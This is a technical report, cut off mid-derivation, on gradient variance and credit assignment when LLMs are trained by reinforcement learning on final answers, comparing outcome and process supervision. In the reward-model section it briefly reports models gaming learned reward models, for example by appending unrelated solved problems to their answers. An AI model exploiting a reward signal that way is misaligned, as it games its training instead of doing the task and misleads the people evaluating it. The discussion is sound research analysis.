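# Credit assignment when many reasoning chains lead to the same answer: gradient variance, and outcome versus process supervision

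## How a model is trained on final answers

A large language model writes text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. Given a mathematics problem, it usually writes out some working before giving a final answer. This report calls that working a *chain*; other names include chain of thought, rationale and trace. A *rollout* is one sampled attempt at a problem, including both the chain and the final answer.

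Much of the training that makes models good at mathematics is reinforcement learning on rollouts. The model attempts problems with known answers, a program checks whether each final answer is correct, and the training algorithm adjusts the model's parameters to make successful attempts more likely. Because the program checks only the final answer, a reasoning chain of thousands of tokens gets a single bit of feedback, and very different chains that end in the same number get the same feedback. Working out which of many decisions led to a result is the *credit assignment problem*, a term that goes back to Marvin Minsky in 1961.

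### One training step

*DeepSeek-R1* (2025) gives the settings that the Chinese company DeepSeek used to train R1-Zero, a model trained on reasoning tasks by reinforcement learning alone. At each step, the current model wrote 16 rollouts for each of 32 problems, 512 in all, drawing each token from its own unaltered probabilities. For mathematics, the model had to put its answer in a fixed place, such as a box, so that a simple rule could find it and compare it with the known answer. The model received a second reward, of equal weight, for enclosing its working in the prescribed tags, regardless of the content. The algorithm used these rewards to change the parameters slightly, and the updated model went on to the next problems. Over 10,400 steps, accuracy on the 2024 papers of AIME, an American high-school mathematics competition, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%.

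### The objective and its gradient

Write $x$ for the problem, $z$ for the chain, $y$ for the final answer and $\theta$ for the model's parameters. The model is a probability distribution over chains, followed by a distribution over answers given a chain:

$$\pi_\theta(z, y \mid x) = \pi_\theta(z \mid x)\,\pi_\theta(y \mid x, z).$$

Let $y^*$ be the correct answer, and let the *outcome reward* $R(y)$ be 1 if $y = y^*$ and 0 otherwise. The expected reward on a problem is then the *success probability*, the chance that a rollout from the current model ends in the correct answer:

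$$p_\theta(x) = \mathbb{E}[R(y)] = \sum_z \pi_\theta(z \mid x)\,\pi_\theta(y^* \mid x, z).$$

Training tries to raise the average of $p_\theta(x)$ over all problems.

The sum runs over every chain the model could write, and nobody can compute it, since the number of possible texts grows exponentially with their length. Sampling is the obvious way out, but Shen, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *A First-Principles Derivation of LLM Policy Optimization*, point out a snag. Differentiating the sum directly gives $\sum R\,\nabla_\theta \pi_\theta$, which is not an average over the model's own rollouts, so rollouts cannot estimate it. The remedy is the identity $\nabla_\theta \pi_\theta = \pi_\theta \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta$, which is just the chain rule for the logarithm, rearranged. It gives

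$$\nabla_\theta\, p_\theta(x) = \sum_{z,y} R(y)\,\nabla_\theta \pi_\theta(z,y \mid x) = \mathbb{E}\big[R(y)\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(z,y \mid x)\big].$$

Now the right-hand side is an average over rollouts. The algorithm samples some, computes the bracket for each, and takes the mean. The probability of a text is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, so the logarithm splits into a sum:

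$$\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(z,y \mid x) = \sum_t \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a_t \mid s_t),$$

where $a_t$ is the token at position $t$ and $s_t$ is the problem plus everything written before that token.

This is the *policy gradient*, where "policy" is the reinforcement-learning term for the model that chooses actions. The sampled version is the REINFORCE algorithm, which Ronald Williams published in 1992. The reward is outside the sum over tokens, so it multiplies every token's term in a rollout by the same number. With a reward of 0 or 1, wrong rollouts contribute nothing, and the update amounts to training the model to imitate its own correct rollouts.

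### Four terms, with an example

A word problem from GSM8K, a collection of grade-school math problems, will help explain the vocabulary. *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback* (Uesato, Kushman and colleagues, 2022) used GSM8K to make the first thorough comparison of the two kinds of feedback. In the problem, Tyrion changes his face mask twice every time he goes out, and he goes out three times a day. How many masks does he use in two days? The answer is 12. The probabilities below are invented.

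The *score function* is the gradient $\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta$ of a sampled text's log-probability. For the rollout "3 × 2 = 6 masks a day, 6 × 2 = 12", it is the direction in parameter space that makes this exact wording more likely.

A *baseline* is a reference value that the algorithm subtracts from the reward. If the model solves the mask problem half the time, a baseline of 0.5 turns a correct rollout's reward into +0.5 and a wrong one's into −0.5, so failures now carry information too. Subtracting it leaves the expected gradient unchanged, provided the baseline $b$ does not depend on the rollout it is applied to, because

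$$\mathbb{E}[b\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta] = b \sum \nabla_\theta \pi_\theta = b\,\nabla_\theta 1 = 0.$$

What does change is the *gradient variance*, meaning how much the estimate differs from one random batch of rollouts to another.

The *step value* of a partly written chain is the probability that the model will succeed if it continues from there. Before writing anything, the model has a 0.5 chance of reaching 12. After "3 × 2 = 6 masks a day" the chance might be 0.9, and after "3 + 2 = 5 masks a day" it might be 0.05.

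The *advantage* of a step is how much better it is than the model's average behaviour from the same point. Because writing a step only appends it to the text, the advantage equals the step value after the step minus the step value before it. The step "3 × 2 = 6 masks a day" has an advantage of 0.9 − 0.5 = +0.4, and "3 + 2 = 5 masks a day" has an advantage of −0.45.

These advantages sum to the final reward minus the starting probability of success. If the good first step raises that probability from 0.5 to 0.9 and the second raises it to 1, their advantages are +0.4 and +0.1, which sum to 1 − 0.5 = 0.5. An algorithm that has only the final answer can compute this total, given an estimate of the starting probability, but not how much each step contributed.

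Two popular methods, RLOO (REINFORCE Leave-One-Out) and GRPO (Group Relative Policy Optimization), compute the baseline from rollouts on the same problem. RLOO subtracts the mean reward of the *other* rollouts in the group. GRPO subtracts the mean of the whole group and divides by the group's standard deviation. Suppose 4 of 16 rollouts are correct. RLOO gives each correct rollout an advantage of 1 − 3/15 = 0.8 and each wrong one 0 − 4/15, about −0.27; GRPO gives about 1.7 and −0.6. Methods of this type attach the same advantage to every token in the rollout (Lambert, 2025, *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*). The older method PPO (Proximal Policy Optimization) instead trains a second network to predict a value at each token, which requires keeping another large model in memory.

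### Three chains, one answer

Here are three ways of getting to 12 masks.

- Counting by the day: 3 outings × 2 masks = 6 masks a day, and 6 masks × 2 days = 12 masks.
- Counting by the outing: 3 outings × 2 days = 6 outings, and 6 outings × 2 masks = 12 masks.
- A garbled version: 3 × 2 = 6 masks a day; then, on the grounds that Tyrion "goes out 6 face masks" daily and that a day has two days in it, 6 × 2 = 12 masks.

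The garbled chain is real output from a model that Uesato and colleagues trained on final answers, and they chose it as an example of a bad chain. All three chains contain the same two multiplications and differ only in what the numbers stand for. An answer check gives each chain a reward of 1, which creates three difficulties.

One is noise in the gradient estimate. Most of the correct rollouts may count by the day in one batch and by the outing in the next. Even if the success rate is the same in both, the two estimated gradients raise the probability of different words. Lambert attributes the high variance to random sampling and the small number of rollouts behind each estimate, and adds that rewards of only 0 or 1 make it worse.

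Training on final answers also doesn't distinguish good steps from bad ones within a rollout. If a rollout correctly finds "6 masks a day" but then adds where it should multiply (6 + 2 = 8), both steps receive the same negative advantage. This is a minor problem with two steps, but chains have become much longer. In *From Reasoning to Agentic*, a survey of credit assignment methods, Zhang (2026) puts a typical solution to a GSM8K-level problem at about 500 tokens and solutions to hard competition problems at 10,000 to 30,000 or more, with DeepSeek-R1 averaging around 23,000 on AIME 2025. Training itself causes part of this growth. R1-Zero's chains lengthened steadily as it learned, and after 8,200 training steps DeepSeek doubled the maximum length from 32,768 to 65,536 tokens. Zhang calls a uniform advantage "a crude approximation" that nonetheless works for shorter rollouts.

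The remaining difficulty is that wrong reasoning can be rewarded. In the garbled chain, the arithmetic is right and only the sentences around it are nonsense. Xiao and Zhu (2026), in the textbook *Foundations of Large Language Models*, give a more serious case. Asked to solve 2x + 4 = 10, a model might write that x must be half of 10, which is 5, but 5 − 2 = 3, so x = 3. The answer is correct, and the steps could be a clumsy way of dividing both sides by 2. But if the 2 that the model subtracts is the coefficient of x, the same method gives 3 for 2x + 6 = 10, where the answer is 2. *FAPO* (2025) calls such rollouts flawed positives, notes that a rule-based outcome reward gives them the same positive signal as fully correct ones, and proposes a penalty for them.

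More sampling does not help equally with all three problems. Averaging over more rollouts reduces the noise. It also reduces the confusion about steps, but slowly. A phrase that makes no difference to success has an advantage of zero, so over enough rollouts the updates that raise and lower its probability cancel out. More sampling does not remove the reward for faulty chains, because that problem comes from the objective rather than the gradient estimate. A faulty chain that reaches 12 contributes to the success probability, so even the exact gradient, computed over all possible chains, would reinforce it.

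### Feedback on outcomes and feedback on steps

The training described so far uses *outcome supervision*, which gives feedback only on the final answer. *Process supervision* gives feedback on each step of the chain, much as a teacher might point to the line with the mistake instead of just writing "wrong" at the bottom of the page.

Either kind of feedback can come from a *reward model*, a second model (usually another language model) that learns to score solutions. An *outcome reward model*, or ORM, learns from final-answer labels to predict whether a solution is correct. A *process reward model*, or PRM, learns to score each step. In Uesato and colleagues' version, both models make a prediction after every step but are trained on different labels. For the ORM, every step gets the same label as the solution's final answer. For the PRM, a human annotator finds the first step with a major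 mistake, and that step and all later ones count as incorrect. If we divide the garbled mask chain into a first calculation, a second calculation and a final answer, the labels are correct, correct, correct for the ORM and correct, incorrect, incorrect for the PRM.

An ORM also differs from an outcome reward. When the correct answer is known, the reward can be computed by comparing two numbers, without a learned model. An ORM is useful for problems that come without answers. It is also slightly different from a value function, which estimates the value of a step, although both predict eventual success from a partial chain. Lambert distinguishes them by the source of their targets: an ORM learns from a fixed set of labelled solutions, whereas a value function normally learns from the current model's rollouts, so its targets change as the model changes.

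"PRM" also covers two things, because Xiao and Zhu describe both human annotation and an automatic way to label steps. In the automatic method, the model continues from a step many times, and the label is how often it reaches the right answer. This estimates the step's value, but a step can have a high value and still be wrong. For example, if the model nearly always reaches the correct answer, 12, after writing that there are two days in a day, that false sentence will get a high label.

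### Choosing solutions and supplying rewards

People use reward models for two jobs, and results from one often get quoted as if they settled the other.

The simpler use of a reward model is to choose among finished solutions. In *best-of-N* selection, the model writes N solutions to a problem and the reward model picks the one with the highest score. *Learning Process Rewards via Reasoning State Propagation* (2026), which proposes a way of training PRMs, tests them this way with N between 8 and 128. Uesato and colleagues drew 96 solutions per problem and used a variant that adds up the scores of solutions with the same final answer, then picks the answer with the largest total. Neither method changes the parameters of the model that wrote the solutions. The reward model can only rank solutions that have already been written, and a mistake in its scores does harm only when it moves a bad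 solution to the top.

A reward model can also supply rewards during training, where its score replaces $R$ in the policy gradient. *DeepSeekMath* (2024), the paper that introduced GRPO, tested two forms of this. With outcome supervision, the reward model scores the whole solution, and every token's advantage is that score normalised within the group. With process supervision, the reward model gives a score at the end of each step, and a token's advantage is the sum of the normalised scores from its own step onward, so tokens in different steps can receive different advantages.

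Training tests a reward model far more severely than selection does, because the model being trained shifts towards whatever scores well, including outputs that the reward model scores highly by mistake. A PRM that picks well among 128 finished solutions may therefore still work poorly as a training reward. *ScalePRM* (2025) reports a run in which models learned to append unrelated problems, which they had already solved, to their solutions. DeepSeek used neither ORMs nor PRMs in R1-Zero's reasoning training because it had found that learned reward models were open to this kind of exploitation at large scale.

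*Expert iteration*, the form of reinforcement learning that Uesato and colleagues used, combines selection and training. The model writes many solutions, a filter or a reward model selects some, the model trains to imitate the selected ones, and the cycle repeats. If the filter keeps all and only the solutions with the correct answer, the first imitation step on a problem points in the same direction as the sampled policy gradient with a reward of 0 or 1 and no baseline.

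## Why many chains behind one answer make the gradient noisy

A model small enough to have no tokens at all shows how much noise the variety of chains can add to the gradient.

### A model with K chains

Suppose a model answers a problem by picking one of $K$ fixed chains, all equally likely. Each chain has a fixed answer, and a fraction $p$ of the chains have the right one, so the model succeeds with probability $p$. Each chain has one parameter of its own, a *logit*. Raising it makes that chain more likely and all the others slightly less likely.

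Let $R_k$ be 1 if chain $k$ is right and 0 if it is wrong. The derivative of the success probability with respect to chain $k$'s logit is $(R_k - p)/K$, so the true gradient raises every right chain by the same amount and lowers every wrong chain by the same amount. There are $pK$ right chains and $(1-p)K$ wrong ones. The squared length of the gradient (the sum of its squared entries) is therefore

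$$\|\nabla p\|^2 = \frac{pK(1-p)^2 + (1-p)K\,p^2}{K^2} = \frac{p(1-p)}{K}.$$

The training algorithm cannot see this vector. It samples one chain $k$ and, with $p$ itself as the baseline, computes

$$\hat g = (R_k - p)\left(e_k - \tfrac{1}{K}\mathbf{1}\right),$$

where $e_k$ has a 1 in position $k$ and zeros elsewhere, and $\mathbf{1}$ is all ones. The second bracket is the score function. Its squared length is $1 - 1/K$ whichever chain comes up, and $(R_k - p)^2$ averages $p(1-p)$. Variance is the mean squared length of the estimate minus the squared length of its mean:

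$$\mathrm{Var}(\hat g) = p(1-p)\left(1-\tfrac{1}{K}\right) - \frac{p(1-p)}{K} = p(1-p)\left(1-\tfrac{2}{K}\right).$$

Dividing the variance by the squared gradient gives a noise-to-signal ratio of exactly $K-2$, which doesn't depend on the success probability. Averaging $n$ independent estimates divides the variance by $n$, so it takes $K-2$ rollouts to reduce the variance to the squared gradient.

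Suppose $K = 4$ and $p = 1/2$, with chains 1 and 2 right (for example, counting Tyrion's masks by the day and by the outing) and chains 3 and 4 wrong. The true gradient is (0.125, 0.125, −0.125, −0.125), with squared length 0.0625. If the model samples chain 1, the estimate is (0.375, −0.125, −0.125, −0.125). An update along this estimate makes counting by the day more likely and counting by the outing less likely, even though both are right, because only the first was sampled. The variance is 0.125, twice the squared gradient. With $K = 1{,}000$ and the same $p$, the squared gradient shrinks to 0.00025 and the variance grows to 0.2495, 998 times the squared gradient.

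If the model instead chooses directly between a right and a wrong answer, with one logit for each, every sample at $p = 1/2$ gives the estimate (0.25, −0.25). This equals the true gradient, so the variance is zero. At other success probabilities the ratio is $(1-2p)^2/(p(1-p))$, which is only 1.3 at $p = 1/4$. With the same reward and the same $p = 1/4$, a model with 1,000 chains still has a ratio of 998.

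In the four-chain example at $p = 1/2$, averaging the estimates from the two right chains gives the true gradient exactly, and so does averaging those from the two wrong chains. All the noise therefore comes from which right chain or which wrong chain the model happened to write, and none comes from whether the model was right or wrong.

### From K chains to real ones

The ratio counts every chain, so extra wrong chains raise it as much as extra right ones. One right chain among 1,000 gives the same ratio, 998, as 500 right chains. The problem is the variety of chains on both sides, not specifically the number of routes to the right answer. Splitting one side alone raises the ratio only a little. If a single right chain holds half the probability and the other half is spread over more and more wrong chains, the ratio levels off at 2, because the right chain's logit keeps a large gradient.

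A bigger reservation is that real chains share parameters. A parameter change that makes a language model more likely to write "3 × 2 = 6 masks a day" affects every chain that contains the phrase, and probably many that contain something like it. Suppose a chain consists of $T$ two-way choices, each with its own pair of logits, and only the first choice affects the answer. The rest affect only style, such as whether to write "so" or "hence". At $p = 1/2$, each sample gives the exact gradient for the first choice, with squared length 1/8. Every other choice adds 1/8 of variance and no signal, so the ratio of variance to squared gradient length is $T - 1$. With ten choices, there are 1,024 different chains but the ratio is only 9, compared with 1,022 if each chain had its own free logit.

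The number of possible texts is therefore a poor guide to how noisy the gradient is. The effective number of chains depends on how the parameters link them, and it can only be found by measurement.

### Sampling the chain and sampling the answer

The law of total variance separates the noise from a rollout's two random draws, the chain and then the answer. Let $p_z$ be the probability of a correct answer once the model has written chain $z$. *MMR1* (2025), a paper on training models to reason about images as well as text, splits the variance of a 0-or-1 reward like this:

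$$\mathrm{Var}(R) = \underbrace{\mathbb{E}_z[p_z(1-p_z)]}_{\text{sampling the answer}} + \underbrace{\mathrm{Var}_z(p_z)}_{\text{sampling the chain}}.$$

In mathematics, the chain usually ends by stating its result. After "6 masks × 2 days = 12 masks", the model only has to copy the 12. If half of the chains have $p_z = 0.99$ and the other half have $p_z = 0.01$, sampling the answer contributes 0.0099 to the variance and sampling the chain contributes 0.2401, which is 96% of the total of 0.25.

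The same law applies to the gradient itself, as *SATORI-R1* (2025) notes in an analysis of GRPO. Write $s_z$ for the score of the chain, $s_y$ for the score of the answer given the chain, and $b$ for the baseline. One rollout contributes $(R-b)(s_z + s_y)$, and averaging this over answers with the chain held fixed gives

$$(p_z - b)\,s_z + \nabla_\theta\, p_z.$$

The variance of this expression across chains is the part of the gradient's variance that comes from sampling the chain. The rest comes from sampling the answer, and it is the variance around this expression for a fixed chain. If the chain determines the answer, this second part is almost zero. The reward no longer varies, and $s_y$ is close to zero because the model was nearly certain to write that answer. Averaging over the answer analytically would then remove very little noise.

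The two papers draw opposite lessons from their decompositions. *SATORI-R1* treats lower reward variance as an advantage because it steadies the gradient, whereas *MMR1* deliberately picks problems on which the reward varies a lot. The K-chain model suggests why both can sound right. The reward variance $p(1-p)$ multiplies both the squared gradient and the noise, so changing it scales them by the same factor, and their ratio for a single problem stays at $K-2$.

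*MMR1* estimates the answer part of the variance by $\hat p(1-\hat p)$, where $\hat p$ is the observed pass rate on the problem, but that quantity estimates the total variance. Isolating the answer part requires holding a chain fixed and resampling what follows. *Why Tree-Style Branching Matters for Thought Advantage Estimation in GRPO* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) did this with a 3-billion-parameter model, drawing four continuations after each fixed "thought". On mathematics problems, the reward variance among continuations averaged 0.0963. A 0-or-1 reward has a variance of at most 0.25, so at least 38.5% of the total variance arose after the thought had ended. For 46.6% of the thoughts, the four continuations included both right and wrong answers.

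The measurement shows that a model can still go wrong after it has finished planning. It is weaker evidence against the claim that the chain dominates than it looks. In the mathematics format, the continuation contained written working as well as the answer, so the cut fell in the middle of the chain, in this terminology.

Latent reasoning, in which a model does its intermediate thinking in continuous vectors instead of text, is a clearer exception. *Latent Thought Credit* (2026) reports that the answer part was 1.54 times the thought part before reinforcement learning. By the end of training, the thought part had fallen from 0.0244 to 0.0043, while the answer part was 0.0568, about 13 times as large. Presumably a latent thought does not spell out the result, so more of the result depends on the answer stage.

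Nothing limits the split to a single cut. *The Variance of Thought* (2026) applies the law at each step in turn. For text, where a step only adds to what is already there, the result is that the remaining reward variance equals the variance of the step value over possible next steps, plus the average variance remaining after that step. Repeating this down the chain gives

$$p(1-p) = \sum_t \mathbb{E}\big[(\text{advantage of step } t)^2\big].$$

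In the mask problem, suppose the first step changes the success probability from 0.5 to either 0.9 or 0.05. The better first step must then have a probability of about 0.53. The first step accounts for 0.18 of the total reward variance of 0.25, or 72%, and everything later accounts for the remaining 0.07. Per-step baselines try to exploit this kind of structure.

### Longer chains

With the same advantage $A$ on every token, a rollout of $L$ tokens contributes

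$$A\,(s_1 + s_2 + \dots + s_L),$$

where $s_t$ is now the score of token $t$. Two sources give different accounts of how the variance of this sum grows. He, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *VL Norm*, ignore the covariances between tokens and assume that each token contributes about the same variance $V$, which makes the total $V \cdot L$. Jang (2026), in *AlphaGo Podcast Errata*, a correction to remarks about variance that he had made on a podcast, keeps the covariances. There are $L(L-1)/2$ pairs of tokens, so if every pair has a positive covariance, the total can grow with $L^2$.

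Going from a 500-token GSM8K solution to a 23,000-token competition solution multiplies the variance by 46 if variance grows linearly with length, and by about 2,100 if it grows quadratically.

For the standard setting, linear growth is the right answer, and the reason is the identity that makes baselines harmless. Given everything written so far, the next token's score averages to zero. The scores of two different tokens are therefore uncorrelated, and

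$$\mathbb{E}\,\|s_1 + \dots + s_L\|^2 = \mathbb{E}\,\|s_1\|^2 + \dots + \mathbb{E}\,\|s_L\|^2$$

holds exactly. With a reward of 0 or 1 and a baseline between 0 and 1, the advantage is never larger than 1 in size, so multiplying by it cannot push the mean squared length above this sum. The variance is then at most proportional to length, provided that the rollouts come from the current model and that a token's squared score is about as large late in the chain as early on.

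Growth is quadratic only if one of these conditions fails. If the algorithm reuses rollouts from an older version of the model, the token scores no longer average to zero under the new parameters, and small offsets in the same direction can accumulate over thousands of tokens. Rewards that add up over tokens also break the bound, because the multiplier then grows with length. Jang's $L^2$ comes from counting terms and is, as he says, a worst case.

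He et al. checked the linear rule on one mathematics question. They drew 128 responses from Qwen2.5-7B, one of Alibaba's open models, and computed each response's gradient for some of the weights in the last layer. The gradient's squared distance from the average rose in proportion to the response's length. A test on one question and one layer is limited evidence, though the argument above gives a reason to expect the result.

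The signal does not necessarily grow with the noise. Text that makes no difference to success, such as the choice between "so" and "hence", adds nothing to the expected gradient but still adds its full share of the variance. If a model learns to write five times as much around the same decisive steps, its gradient becomes about five times noisier relative to the signal.

Training methods therefore often divide by length. GRPO divides each rollout's contribution by that rollout's length. DAPO, a later variant, divides the group's summed contributions by the group's total length, and Dr. GRPO, another variant, divides by a constant. He and colleagues show that, under the linear rule, GRPO's choice has the lowest noise relative to the size of the update. For two rollouts of 1,000 and 9,000 tokens, the relative noise is 30 under GRPO and 50 under the other two, in the same units. However, GRPO's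 updates shrink as chains lengthen, so He and colleagues propose weights proportional to $1/L$ that always add up to the same total. On CountDown, a number puzzle, adding these weights to DAPO brought a 3-billion-parameter model to 86.6% accuracy in 375 steps instead of 1,000.

They describe the rule as unbiased, which holds if short and long rollouts estimate the same gradient. That assumption is doubtful in practice. If wrong attempts tend to run long, weighting by $1/L$ systematically reduces their penalty.

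### Baselines from the group

In the K-chain model with many chains, the variance of a one-rollout estimate is about $p$ without a baseline and about $p(1-p)$ with baseline $p$, so the baseline removes a fraction $p$ of the variance. That is 90% on a problem the model solves nine times in ten, but only 10% on one it solves one time in ten. No baseline of this kind affects the factor $K$, because the baseline is the same whichever correct chain the model wrote.

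Nobody knows $p$ exactly, so RLOO and GRPO estimate it from the group. Suppose the model makes four attempts at the mask problem and only the first is right. The mean reward is 0.25, and subtracting it gives advantages of 0.75, −0.25, −0.25 and −0.25. The leave-one-out baseline for each attempt is the mean reward of the other three, which is 0 for the first attempt and 1/3 for each wrong one. The advantages are then 1, −1/3, −1/3 and −1/3.

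For any rewards in a group of four, the leave-one-out advantages are exactly 4/3 times the group-mean ones. The group mean includes the rollout's own reward, which breaks the rule that a rollout's baseline must not depend on that rollout. *U-Statistics-Powered LLM Reasoning* (Gong, Ye and colleagues, 2026) points out that this subtracts $1/G$ of the true gradient in expectation, where $G$ is the group size, leaving $(G-1)/G$ of it. The direction is unaffected, and a slightly larger learning rate makes up for the difference.

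Zhou, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *Demystifying Group Relative Policy Optimization*, rewrite the leave-one-out estimate as an average over all pairs of rollouts:

$$\tfrac{1}{2}\,(s_i - s_j)(R_i - R_j),$$

where $s_i$ is now the score of the whole of rollout $i$. A pair with equal rewards contributes nothing. In the mask example, three of the six pairs count, and each one moves probability from a wrong rollout's wording to the right one's. A group in which every rollout is right, or every one is wrong, produces no gradient at all.

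The pair form belongs to a well-studied class of estimators called U-statistics, for which exact variance formulas exist. For one problem, Gong and colleagues' version is

$$\mathrm{Var} = \frac{c_2}{G} + \frac{c_3}{G(G-1)}.$$

Here $c_2$ is the variance of a single-rollout estimate that uses the exact success probability $p$ as its baseline, and $c_3$ is $p(1-p)$ times the mean squared length of the score, plus the squared length of the true gradient. The $c_2$ term would remain even if $p$ were known, and the $c_3$ term is the variance added by estimating $p$.

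In the K-chain model $c_3 = p(1-p)$, which is close to $c_2$ when $K$ is large, so the formula simplifies to about $c_2/(G-1)$. This means $G$ rollouts with the leave-one-out baseline give about as much noise as $G-1$ rollouts with the exact baseline. For 1,000 chains, $p = 1/2$ and four rollouts, the noise-to-signal ratio is 499 with no baseline, 333 with leave-one-out (or the group mean, since rescaling does not change the ratio) and 250 with the exact $p$. With 16 rollouts, estimating $p$ adds only about 7% to the variance. Most of the noise remains, and only more rollouts or a finer-grained signal can reduce it.

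Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive Rollout Allocation for Online Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, derive the same dependence on $p$ and group size. For rewards of +1 and −1, they give the leave-one-out variance as $4\sigma_Z^2\,p(1-p)/(G-1)$. Their constant is less trustworthy because they replace each score vector with its length to simplify the algebra, and $\sigma_Z^2$ is the variance of those lengths. In the K-chain model, all scores have the same length and differ only in direction, so the formula would give zero variance. They also assume that a rollout's reward is uncorrelated with the length of its score. If the algorithm also divides advantages by the group's standard deviation, the factor $p(1-p)$ drops out, and Zhu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Bridging SFT and RL*, give the variance as roughly the mean squared score length divided by the group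 size.

A better baseline could lower the variance somewhat. With four rollouts and $p = 1/2$, the mean reward of the other three typically differs from $p$ by 0.29. In *Shrinking the Variance*, Zeng, Zhou and colleagues (2025) pull each problem's average towards the average across all problems in the batch, using a classical result that this lowers the total error when estimating many means at once. They prove that the method lowers the gradient variance, and they report steadier training. Even a perfect estimate of $p$ would cut the variance by only a quarter in groups of four and by about 6% in groups of 16.

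The baseline that minimises variance can differ from the exact $p$, because it weights each rollout's reward by the squared norm of its score, which is larger for long rollouts. If wrong attempts have twice the squared norm of right ones at $p = 1/2$, the best baseline is 1/3 instead of 1/2, and it lowers the mean squared size of the estimate by 11%. *Variance-Aware Baselines and Adaptive Learning Rates for Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2025) derives a variance-optimal baseline for training that also penalises drift from a reference model, and reports that this baseline improved results on Qwen3-4B-Base.

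### Measurements on real models

Zhou and colleagues compared the three kinds of baseline. They wrote 500 arithmetic questions, computed gradients for three versions of a 0.5-billion-parameter Qwen model, and measured the error of each estimator at group sizes from 4 to 64. The error was largest without a baseline in every case. Leave-one-out was close to the exact baseline with 8 rollouts and nearly indistinguishable from it with 32 or 64, roughly as the formula predicts.

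Gong and colleagues measured the components of the variance during training, which gives a rough idea of the effective number of chains. They drew 3,200 rollouts on each of 3,200 problems (640 rollouts on each of 640 problems for the hardest set) and used only the last 4 of the model's 28 blocks of layers. Besides $c_2$ and $c_3$, they estimated $c_1$, which is how much the true gradient varies between problems. The table gives their reported values of $c_3/c_2$ and $c_3/c_1$, along with $c_2/c_1$, calculated from those two.

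| Task | $c_3/c_2$ | $c_3/c_1$ | $c_2/c_1$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base conversion | 0.93 | 7.0 | 7.5 |
| Decimal arithmetic | 1.01 | 28 | 28 |
| Prime factorisation | 0.91 | 41 | 45 |
| GSM8K | 0.92 | 291 | 316 |
| DAPO-Math-17k (harder mathematics problems) | 0.93 | 507 | 545 |

The first column is close to 1 throughout, as in the K-chain model with many chains, so the rule that $G$ rollouts are worth $G-1$ holds for real models. The last column is an upper bound on the noise-to-signal ratio, because the average squared length of a problem's true gradient is at least $c_1$. On GSM8K, the noise in one rollout is therefore at most about 316 times the signal, averaged over problems. A K-chain model would need 318 chains to be that noisy. Far more texts than that could solve a GSM8K problem, and shared parameters presumably account for most of the difference. The ratios rise from the short mechanical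 tasks to the word problems and the harder mathematics, although the last row comes from a different, larger model.

These numbers also affect how best to divide a fixed number of rollouts into groups. Larger groups give a better baseline but cover fewer problems. Gong and colleagues show that the error is smallest at $G = 1 + \sqrt{c_3/c_1}$, which is about 18 for GSM8K, 24 for DAPO-Math-17k and 4 for base conversion. When Zhou and colleagues trained on GSM8K with 1,024 rollouts per step, groups of 32 did best at nearly every checkpoint, but over five runs most of the differences between group sizes were not statistically significant.

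A different kind of evidence comes from preference training, where the model learns from pairs in which one response is preferred to the other. Ideally, training would compare the total probability of each final answer, summed over all the chains that could precede it. In practice, it uses only the one chain sampled with each answer. Zhu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *From Noisy Traces to Stable Gradients*, measured how much randomness this adds. They drew five responses per question from three reasoning models, once in the normal way and once with an empty chain, so that the model answered directly. For each question, they computed the variance of the response's log-probability, including any chain, and then averaged the variances over questions.

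| Model | Variance, with chain ÷ without | Length, with chain ÷ without | Variance ratio ÷ length ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Qwen-7B | 10.17 | 3.17 | 3.2 |
| R1-Qwen-1.5B | 3.68 | 2.72 | 1.4 |
| R1-0528-Qwen3-8B | 1.23 | 1.86 | 0.7 |

The often-quoted tenfold increase in variance comes from only one of the three models. In the strongest model, chains raised the variance by only 23%. Longer text has a more variable log-probability anyway, so the last column roughly adjusts for length by assuming that variance grows in proportion to it. After this adjustment, chains made R1-Qwen-7B's text about three times as variable and R1-0528-Qwen3-8B's somewhat less variable. In all three models, the chains were harder to predict than the answers, with an average surprise per token 1.15 to 1.73 times as high.

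More importantly, the comparison measures the variance of log-probabilities, not of gradients. The two are related, since the log-probability of a sampled text and its gradient are both sums over tokens, but a token can be surprising without having a large effect on the parameters, and no general rule converts one variance ratio into the other. Responding with an empty chain also differs from averaging over all chains, so the comparison does not isolate the noise that perfect averaging would remove.

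Zhu and colleagues then trained on an equal mixture of the gradient with chains and the gradient with empty chains. On general conversation, this beat the best existing method by up to 7.8 percentage points in win rate. Across six mathematics benchmarks, each model averaged about one point higher than with standard preference training. They prove that the equal mixture cuts the variance due to sampled chains to a quarter, but halving any gradient does the same and also shrinks the signal. Their stronger theorem concerns the mixing weight that minimises the total error, but in the experiments they set the weight to 0.5. The mixture also trains on a second set of preference pairs, collected without chains, so some of the improvement may come from the extra data rather than a steadier gradient.

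## Treating the chain as a hidden variable

When a model is trained on final answers, the data include the problem and the answer but not the chain between them. The chain is therefore a *latent variable*, meaning that it helps produce the answer but isn't recorded. Statisticians have well-tested ways to average over latent variables instead of relying on a single sampled value. These methods are worth trying because group baselines leave most of the noise from varied chains in place.

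### A sum over chains and a bound on its logarithm

The quantity to raise is still the success probability,

$$p = \sum_z \pi_\theta(z \mid x)\,p_z, \qquad p_z = \pi_\theta(y^* \mid x, z).$$

In statistics this is the *marginal likelihood* of the correct answer. For chains of 500 tokens and a vocabulary of 100,000, the sum has about $10^{2500}$ terms, far too many to compute. Averaging $p_z$ over sampled chains gives an unbiased estimate of $p$, but most latent-variable methods maximise $\log p$, and the logarithm of an average differs from the average of the logarithms. If half the chains have $p_z = 0.99$ and half have $p_z = 0.01$, then $p = 0.5$ and $\log p = -0.69$, but $\log p_z$ averages −2.31, the logarithm of about 0.1.

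The average of the logarithms can never exceed the logarithm of the average. This is Jensen's inequality, and it gives a lower bound that sampling can handle. Take any distribution $q$ over chains, multiply and divide each term of the sum by $q(z)$, and move the logarithm inside:

$$\log p = \log \sum_z q(z)\,\frac{\pi_\theta(z \mid x)\,p_z}{q(z)} \;\ge\; \mathbb{E}_q[\log p_z] - \mathrm{KL}\big(q \,\|\, \pi_\theta(z \mid x)\big).$$

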